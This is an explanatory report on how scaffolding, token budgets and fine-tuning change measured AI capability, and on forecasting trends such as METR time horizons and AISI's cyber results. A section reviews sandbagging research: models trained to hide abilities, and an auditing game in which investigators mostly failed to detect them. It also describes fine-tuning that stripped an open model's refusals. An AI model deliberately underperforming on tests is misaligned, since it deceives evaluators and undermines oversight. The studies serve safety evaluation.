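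Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, found much larger differences. He ran five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with three kinds of scaffolding on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder of two levels, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scores were 28 points apart if runs interrupted by a software fault are excluded, and 14 points apart if they count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Starace predicted before the experiment that more capable models would depend less on scaffolding, but at this level the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

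Starace turned off reasoning mode in every model to save money. A model that can plan at length may need less help from a scaffold that makes it plan, so the differences between scaffolds might be smaller in normal use. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool from the others, which may explain some of the variation in scores. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that the gap closes automatically as models improve. Starace also cites earlier results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with little elicitation and 62.2% with much more.

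Academic papers also often report on models weaker than the best available. *Frontier Lag* (2026) attributes this to publication delays, limited access to models and poor reporting. According to Starace, an audit of 4,766 papers found that the median paper was 10.85 points behind the best available models on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of testing. A forecaster who relies on published studies may therefore be seeing the results of a weaker model as well as weak elicitation.

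Scaffolding can also change how many tokens a model uses to reach the same result. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between coding agents, while the tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. If a test allows few tokens, a model run in an inefficient agent can run out and appear to lack an ability it has.

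### How the token budget limits the score

METR's GPT-4 agents stopped improving before they reached 500,000 tokens per task, so a larger budget would have changed little. On many tests, a larger budget now does make a difference. In June 2026, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates leading models, published *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study of what larger budgets add. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks in mathematics, software, medicine and expert knowledge. They also used earlier AISI results from two sets of cyber tests, which covered ten models in total.

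The researchers used the same simple scaffolding for all six models and changed the usual test conditions in three ways. They raised the budget to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. They used context compaction, in which software replaces the earlier part of a long attempt with a summary written by the model, so that the attempt can continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. They also let the model submit up to 999 answers, although another model stopped the attempt if the first kept submitting nearly the same answer.

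Each model tried every task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, it was told whether each answer was right and stopped once it had a fully correct one. Without feedback, it was told only that its answer had been saved, and had to decide whether to try something else.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
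| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (work at a computer terminal) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the token budget rose 78-fold for Humanity's Last Exam but less than doubled for SWE-Bench Pro. On software tasks, much of the benefit comes below the usual limit. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later article about the research, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench is a better example of a test on which extra tokens hardly help, because its budget grew more than 600-fold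 for almost no gain.

The FrontierMath figure is imprecise because the researchers used only 12 of the benchmark's problems. Each problem is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain is about one and a half problems, and the gain varied widely from model to model.

The cyber results are more worrying. On 71 capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its performance is rising by at least one point per tenfold increase in tokens. Three of the five models tested on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, were also still improving at 100 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise found no plateau across seven models released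 between August 2024 and February 2026.

In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that success rose by about the same amount each time the budget doubled. In symbols,

success rate ≈ S₀ + d × log₂(T / T₀)

where T is the budget, S₀ the success rate at a reference budget T₀, and d the gain from each doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings. If each one added 3 points (an invented figure), the success rate would rise by 13 points. Another 13 points would take a billion tokens, if the pattern lasted that long.

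In AISI's March experiments, about 8% of the tasks required budgets between 10 and 50 million tokens. An average run with the 50-million limit cost around $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60, so an attacker could easily afford the larger budgets. Evaluators pay more because they need many tasks and repeated attempts. At $10 per attempt, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model.

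AISI and Irregular suggest choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high at very small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows and more attempts reach a solution, then rises again when most of the extra spending goes to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would ordinarily cost, but it is too low for finding the most a model can do, because a government or criminal group with a valuable target might well pay for less efficient attempts.

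### Why newer models gain more

Extra tokens help only while a model keeps making useful progress. AISI found that older models often lost track of their work, failed to recover from mistakes or planned badly over long tasks, so they mostly used up a larger token budget and still failed. Newer models are better at keeping track of their work, recovering from mistakes and planning, and can use the extra tokens.

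Suppose a task has 30 stages, and an older model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake at each stage, while a newer one has a 2% chance. If the token budget runs out after ten stages, both models score zero and the test shows no difference between them. With enough tokens for all 30 stages, the older model succeeds about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰) and the newer one about 55% (0.98³⁰).

McFadyen and colleagues separated progress between model generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve at least twice in repeated attempts, how reliably it solved them, and how many tokens it needed. Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks analyzed and were more reliable on all except HealthBench, but they used significantly fewer tokens on only four. On the cyber exercises, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, the gains in tasks solved and reliability were mostly on harder tasks,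 where a small token budget is more likely to cut an attempt short.

In a later article, AISI found that agents need more tokens for tasks that would take a skilled person longer. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long one takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. These are rough averages from cyber and software tasks, but they explain why a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

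Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon on AISI's cyber exercises from about 2 hours to 14, measured at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The horizon grew sevenfold with 20 times as many tokens, so the budget wasn't the only thing limiting the models. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so a forecaster using the smaller one would have underestimated both the models' current ability and its growth.

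### When nobody can mark the answers

The benefit of trying again depends partly on whether anyone can tell the model that it was wrong. On Humanity's Last Exam, the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The gap was wider when counted from the first submission, after which further submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback had a much smaller but still significant benefit on SWE-Bench Pro, and made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks.

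Even the scores without feedback are somewhat generous. McFadyen and colleagues counted an attempt as successful if any of its answers was right, but a real user would still have to pick out the right one. When they scored only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was an exception, because models that found a correct solution tended to keep it.

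A model's score also depends on how evaluators divide its token budget. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance of at least one success was 61% with ten shorter attempts, compared with 42% for a single long attempt using the same total number of tokens. On FrontierMath, splitting the budget added only 3 points on average and slightly lowered the scores of three of the newer models. Evaluators who try only one way of dividing the budget may therefore miss some of what a model can do.

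In the cyber exercises, the model always received feedback on whether it had succeeded. This is fairly realistic for hacking, since an intruder usually finds out whether an exploit worked. Laboratory work gives much slower feedback, so the cyber results would probably overstate how much extra tokens add to practical help with biology. AISI says more generally that extra compute seems to help most where an agent can check its work, and may help less where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy.

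Even in software, the limits are uncertain. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, METR researcher joelbkr argues that many scores would rise if models could use enough tokens, but says that METR doesn't yet know which kinds of task stop benefiting.

### Models that hide what they can do

Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can say how much of it an elicitation method has missed. Researchers work around this problem by training models to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They used the score with the password as the measure of what the model could do, then tried to recover that score without the password.

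On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains much less information. Training on one type of problem often restored performance on others, even when the researchers had used a different password to hide it.

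The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. If many were wrong, or the model couldn't imitate them well, it performed below its true ability however many the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often make up for weak demonstrations if someone could recognise a good answer and the demonstrations weren't too poor. These requirements become a serious limitation if a model exceeds human experts, because there may be nobody who can write good demonstrations or judge the results.

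*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest run by researchers from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests to conceal an ability. Another team had to identify which ones were sandbagging.

In the first phase, the investigators could read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine their internal activity, but couldn't train them. After 160 hours, they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that weren't sandbagging, partly because the other team had given those three odd behaviors that looked suspicious. Once training was allowed, training on a single correct demonstration of the test task restored both sandbagging models to full performance.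 Demonstrations of other tasks didn't work.

The investigators still classified only two of the five models correctly, because the same training sometimes improved the honest models too. It was easier to recover a hidden ability than to prove that a model had hidden it. Recovery matters more for a forecast, since a user can exploit an ability whether or not the model concealed it deliberately.

These results favour fine-tuning over prompting, but they come from artificial cases. Taylor and colleagues used versions of a single base model, and warn that an ability locked behind a password may be easier to recover than one that a model hides to pursue its own goals. Researchers have also built models whose hidden abilities are harder to recover. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) tested a method that changes a model's internal activity without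 retraining it. The method did about as well as fine-tuning on most of the models with hidden abilities, but failed on the most resistant kind.

Outside these experiments, a higher score after fine-tuning is harder to interpret. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model new abilities as well as reveal existing ones. A single example is unlikely to teach much, but a long training run might. If attackers can fine-tune the model themselves, whether the ability is new or already existed hardly affects the risk. If they can only prompt it, the fine-tuned score may overstate what they could get it to do.

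### Fine-tuning an open model to estimate the worst case

Anyone can download and fine-tune an open-weight model, and its developer can't withdraw it later. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers therefore tried to make the larger one as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) assumes a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, first to remove the model's refusals and then to improve its abilities in each field. They didn't release the resulting models.

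Fine-tuning removed the model's refusals with little effect on its general ability. This alone showed that some of the ordinary scores were meaningless. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version also improved on many other biology tests, partly through web browsing, but remained below experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

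Training for cyberattack raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. The original model had never refused the cyber tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and browsing rarely helped. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already tried to correct in extensive earlier training. Other elicitation methods added no more than four points.

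The model could solve more exercises with repeated attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated from a fitted curve that it would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set at least once. An attacker searching published software for flaws could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would risk discovery.

The fine-tuned models did worse than OpenAI's o3 on almost every internal test. In external biology tests run with SecureBio, they did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level of risk, which for biology means giving a novice meaningful help to create a known threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss model didn't reach High in either field. The findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

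This is a much stronger test than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests. But it was still OpenAI's estimate for a model it wanted to release, and Wallace and colleagues list reasons it may fall short of the true maximum. Their training data were limited, and their scaffolding was simpler than some that other researchers had found effective. OpenAI had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the pre-training data, and an attacker might gain more by putting such material back than by further reinforcement learning. A comparison with another OpenAI model without the same filtering suggested that this gain wouldn't be easy to get, but didn't rule it out.

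### Whether well-trained models leave little to elicit

Several of these results suggest the gap may be small for a well-trained model. METR's extra work on GPT-4 added much less than OpenAI's post-training had, and the companies' own coding agents didn't outperform METR's scaffolding in 2026. Determined fine-tuning hardly made gpt-oss better at cyberattacks. A small gap also makes sense because developers now use reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so they have probably found many of the easy improvements before an evaluator starts work.

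That argument is fairly strong for programming and similar tasks, as long as the evaluator uses a generous budget and competent scaffolding. It is weaker for tasks whose results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning has less feedback to learn from and developers may have left more ability unused. Developers also deliberately create a gap between test results and ability when they train a model to refuse dangerous requests. The biology results for gpt-oss show how large that gap can be.

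Even if a developer has trained a model very well, an evaluator who stops it at 2.5 million tokens won't see what it does with 50 million. AISI's results suggest that better training can make this problem worse, because newer models benefit most from the additional tokens.

The argument also applies only to the methods available when the evaluators ran their tests. Redwood Research notes that no test team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which may later find much better methods of post-training or scaffolding. In METR's experiment, for example, about a fifth of the score came from GPQA Diamond questions, and METR's best efforts in early 2024 raised the overall score by only 8 points. By the end of that year, OpenAI had released o1, which scored 29 points higher than GPT-4o on the full GPQA Diamond benchmark. METR had tested modest improvements to existing methods,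 and its result did not indicate how much reasoning training would add.

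## Which forecasting trends have held

Forecasters can partly account for methods not yet invented by extrapolating a trend across many past models, because that trend already includes the effects of new methods. They have based such trends on compute, capability indices and time, and a change in post-training disrupts each differently.

| Starting point | What goes in | What the forecaster extrapolates | How a change in post-training breaks it |
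|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Past models' pre-training FLOP and test scores | The best score that a given amount of compute can buy | The same compute buys a higher score, so the forecast is too low |
| Capability index | Past models' scores on many benchmarks | The index, and its relation to the ability in question | Training improves some abilities much more than the index as a whole |
| Calendar time | Release dates and results on one set of tasks | The rate of improvement | The rate changes, and several releases may pass before anyone can tell |

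Forecasters often combine trends, for instance by projecting an index to a future date and then converting the result into a score on a hacking test. The errors from both steps then add up.

### The best score that compute can buy

A typical model is poor evidence of what its training compute could have achieved, because many people fine-tune models badly or for purposes unrelated to the test. Zhang and colleagues' *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* therefore estimates a ceiling. The researchers collected the scores of about 7,000 open models from 2022 to 2026 on six benchmarks. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. The ceiling follows an S-shaped curve:

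ceiling = y₀ + L / (1 + e^−(a + b × log₁₀ C))

C is the pre-training compute of the base model, y₀ is the lowest value of the ceiling, and L is the most it can rise. a sets where the rise happens, and b sets how steep it is. Ordinary curve fitting would put the curve through the middle of the scores. To move it towards the top, the researchers weighted each point by which a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point by which a model scored below it. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the fitted ceiling is 54% on MATH Level 5, the competition problems on which o1 did so well, and 56% on MMLU-Pro, which mainly tests knowledge.

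Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curve lasts by dividing the models on a public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to each of the first three periods and checked it on the next. If the ceiling marked by the curve hasn't moved, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it. The coverage error is the difference between the actual share and 98%.

This error stayed within two percentage points on four of the six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, the science questions in GPQA, and two sets of reasoning puzzles called BBH and MuSR. In the earliest comparison, too many newer models scored above the old ceiling on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The ceiling on mathematics then kept rising. In a separate fit by model size, the ceiling for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5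 between the start and end of the data. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear lead.

These results support compute as a guide to a model's potential on some tasks. Base models score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, so post-training can add little and the score depends mostly on earlier training. They sit far below the ceiling on mathematics, where better post-training can raise both the scores and the ceiling. The gains came mainly in models with a lot of pre-training compute, which is consistent with the chess experiments, where reinforcement learning added more to stronger base models. By analogy, a compute curve should forecast a model's knowledge of pathogens better than its ability to break into a network, because hacking, like mathematics, has answers that a program can check.

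The four stable results are less impressive than they sound, though. With a target of 98%, a coverage error of two points can mean that 4% of new models exceed the ceiling when the forecaster expected 2%, and those exceptions matter most to someone worried about danger. Including compute also improved the forecast only modestly. The S-shaped curve had an average error of 2.2 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

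Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of periods only over the range of compute that both contained, so their tests also left out the hardest part of forecasting, which is predicting the scores of models larger than those used to fit the curve. Each test looked only one period ahead, usually three months. In a further check on about 2,400 models that were missing from the leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026, the old ceilings mostly still held, again with mathematics as the main exception. That check covered a longer time span, but a government that wants to know what the first run of 10²⁷ FLOP will produce needs a forecast beyond the range of the data.

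The test format may also explain part of the stability. On the four stable benchmarks, the leaderboard had models choose among listed options without writing out any reasoning. MATH and IFEval, where the ceiling moved, required written answers. A reasoning model that can't write out its reasoning loses much of the benefit of its post-training, so GPQA may look stable only because the format hid gains like o1's.

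### Indices and their record

A single benchmark stops being useful once models solve nearly all of it. A capability index lasts longer because it puts many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI describes the usual method for an index it built from several mathematics tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty and a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has an even chance. Fitting all the models and questions together gives each model an ability score, even if no two models took exactly the same tests. Epoch AI set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, in line with its general index, the ECI.

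Forecasters can predict a particular ability by projecting the index to a future date and converting the result into an estimate of that ability. Pimpale and co-authors tested this approach in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), comparing six methods on 38 models. They fitted each method to older models and checked it on newer ones. Some methods predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted an intermediate measure, either a statistical summary of many benchmarks or an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on people's choices between two models' answers. For their actual forecast, they used release date to predict Elo rating and Elo rating to predict benchmark score.

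Pimpale and co-authors predicted that by the start of 2026, agents would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. The best result Anthropic had published by then was about 81%, for Claude Opus 4.5, six points below the higher forecast. With a deliberately minimal agent, Opus 4.5 solved about 74%, 20 points above the lower forecast. The forecasters expected a gap of 33 points between weak and strong elicitation, but it was about 7. They had warned that their method left out recent gains from inference compute and might be too conservative. The most likely explanation for the smaller gap is that developers had trained models to plan, test and correct their own work, which used to require elaborate scaffolding.

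In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a broader test of which shape of trend predicts best. It compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of each record, scored its predictions for the following six months, then added the next release and repeated the process. On the ECI, the mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

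This is good evidence that a change in post-training can break an index trend. It is less useful for forecasting, because nobody could have drawn the second line until several reasoning models existed. Epoch AI also found that several accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure. Curves that are close together for six months can differ enormously after three years, so the test can't show how fast progress will be later.

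The same difficulty arose in late 2026 with Anthropic's internal index, the AECI. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining the company's data and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, so a forecast based on compute alone would have missed it. The team tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

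Outsiders could hardly have seen the change in time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, which the company announced in April 2026, in an otherwise steady trend. When he includes the unreleased models, he estimates a speed-up of about 1.9 times. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways and suspects both a jump at Mythos and a slope 1.63 times as steep afterwards.

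The recent trend on METR's chart is 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old pace, the old pace was about 15 points a year. A forecaster who expected the old pace to resume after a single step would predict 14 points less after one year than someone who expected the new pace to continue. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1.

Index forecasts have a worse record when people use them to estimate performance on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks their own staff give to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. An estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which puts OpenAI's figure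 at about 12 minutes.

Critics replied to Naam that the ECI may be the wrong index to convert, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks staff hand over are impossible. The last point could account for much of the gap. If 15% of the tasks can't be done as set, a model needs to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it will manage that only on short tasks. If more than 20% are impossible, it can't reach 80% at any length. But badly specified tasks are a normal part of work, including an attacker's. The comparison is consistent with the index rising on trend, but it shows that a forecaster can predict the index correctly and still be wrong by a large factor about what someone can do with the model.

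### METR's time horizon and its doubling time

A forecast from calendar time needs no theory of why models improve. METR's time horizon, introduced in March 2025, is the best-known basis for one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

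chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^k)

where t is the time the task takes a person, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. With k = 1 (an invented value), a model with a horizon of two hours would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones. The figure describes the difficulty of the tasks. A model with a two-hour horizon usually takes much less than two hours to finish a two-hour task.

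The 50% success rate at a model's time horizon is an average across tasks. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and was inconsistent on the rest. METR adds that its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions, so the human times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an employee who knows the code.

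Plotted against release dates, the horizons of the best models rise roughly exponentially. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after m months it is

H₀ × 2^(m / d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. METR's first estimate of d was around seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. METR (2026) revised the trend in January with a larger set of 228 tasks, and its figures show how much depends on where the trend begins.

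| Models included | Doubling time with the original tasks, in days | Doubling time with the January 2026 tasks, in days |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196, using old results for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or 110 days. That is little more than half the original figure, but nearly the same as the original tasks gave for models released since 2024, and longer than the January tasks gave. The comparison is rough because the task sets differ, but the simplest reading is that growth sped up around 2024 and has stayed near the new rate since.

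The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours in November 2026, 20 months later. Doubling every seven months would have given about 7 hours, too low by a factor of nearly four, while doubling every 109 days would have given about 48 hours, too high by a factor of 1.8. The more recent 109-day trend was closer, although it was based on far fewer models.

Extrapolating a trend over time can also give a better forecast than reasoning from causes. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, because companies were greatly scaling up reinforcement learning. As an example of such progress, he suggested that the horizon might reach eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of about 2 hours and 20 minutes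 on METR's original tasks, later revised to 3.6 hours on the larger set. He estimated that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, somewhat faster than before but without any very large jump. Companies did scale up reinforcement learning, but this only kept the trend going or steepened it moderately.

A trend over time reflects the combined effect of every cause of progress, including more compute, better data, post-training and longer reasoning. It can therefore hold when one cause weakens as another strengthens, but it can't be used to predict when one will speed up. Suppose the true doubling time of the time horizon suddenly falls from 7 months to 3.5. After m months, the horizon will be 2^(m/7) times the forecast. METR's estimates for single models are imprecise, and the upper end of its 95% interval for Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate. The gap between forecast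 and reality would take more than eight months to grow that large. By then, a one-hour horizon would have grown to more than five hours, compared with a forecast of a little over two.

Some of the apparent speed-up around 2024 may come from the measuring scale. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour in early 2025, so the best models crossed this easy range just as reasoning models arrived. The easy range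 can't explain the rise from one hour to 27, because difficulty increases steadily between those lengths.

The slope of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete tasks, including tasks they attempted and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, whereas a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error wouldn't affect the slope, because multiplying every horizon by the same number only moves the line up or down. The slope could still be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

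The measure has also nearly run out of tasks hard enough for recent models. The January set had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had a measured human time, and the rest relied on estimates. In March, METR (2026) reported that as models solved more of the set, the results depended increasingly on choices in the analysis. Correcting one modelling mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. From May, METR warned that measured horizons above 16 hours were unreliable, and its November update added longer and more open-ended tasks.

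Models did much worse on some open-ended tasks. In one, they had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 3.6-month doubling time therefore applies to tasks whose results someone can check, which makes it a reasonable basis for forecasts about hacking but a much weaker one for forecasts about biological work.

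### What experts expected in virology

No comparable trend exists for help with biological weapons, so forecasters have relied more on expert judgement. For *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 experienced general forecasters between December 2024 and February 2025. It asked them when an AI model would match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work with viruses.

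The median expert didn't expect a model to match the team of virologists on the test until after 2030. OpenAI released o3 within months of the forecast, in April 2025, and tests that the institute ran with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio indicated that it had already reached the team's level. In the paper that introduced the test, o3 scored about 44%, while individual virologists with internet access averaged about 22% on questions matched to their specialities.

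A forecaster tracking pretraining would have had no warning either, because o3's pretraining loss was practically the same as that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. o3's improvement over its predecessor on these questions probably came from post-training and longer reasoning. This is an unusually clear example of the problem, because governments worry about this ability and the base model had hardly improved.

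The median expert in the survey also put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached abilities such as this one. With safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%. Taken literally, the 1.5% estimate has applied since April 2025. But the experts gave it when they thought the ability was years away, and some may have imagined a more generally capable model than o3. A written test also leaves out the manual skill and materials that an attacker would need. The failed forecast is good evidence that experts underestimate how soon a model will pass a test, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous that model is.

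### The jump in cyber ability at Claude Mythos Preview

Cyberattack is the best-documented dangerous capability, because AISI has tested successive models on similar tasks since 2023. AISI estimates time horizons much as METR does, but at an 80% success rate and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. The token limit is low, but it keeps results comparable over time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months, but that estimate was out of date within three months. By February 2026, AISI put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that leaving out any single model changed the newer figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it didn't depend on one model's result.

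Claude Mythos Preview followed in April. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it solved 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial control systems, but it got stuck on the ordinary computing parts.

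AISI later received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the improvement on The Last Ones could be chance. The Cooling Tower result is harder to dismiss because no model had finished that simulation before. The simulated networks had no defenders, and the model paid no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-protected company.

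AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested soon afterwards, both substantially exceeded the eight-month and 4.7-month trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which may not have been the strongest model of its time, had a cyber horizon of 16 minutes when it was released in September 2025. Six months of growth at the faster rate would have raised that to roughly 40 minutes. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more, on every attempt.

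It is impossible to say how far above trend it was, because the test had no harder tasks. Six tasks is also a very small sample. A model able to do only 61% of tasks of this kind would have about a 5% chance of being able to do all six. AISI considers it unclear whether the two models are an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. The break was much smaller on METR's software tasks. By AISI's calculation, including Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time of METR's 80% horizon since late 2024 only from 4.2 months to 4.0. A forecaster tracking general software ability would have seen a model roughly on trend and missed the jump in its hacking ability.

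AISI doesn't explain the jump, and there is no public information on whether scale or post-training caused it. According to dprkay, Mythos succeeded Opus as Anthropic's largest family of models, so a bigger pre-training run is a plausible cause. The newer checkpoint's stronger results suggest that later training mattered too, but AISI doesn't say what changed between the two versions.

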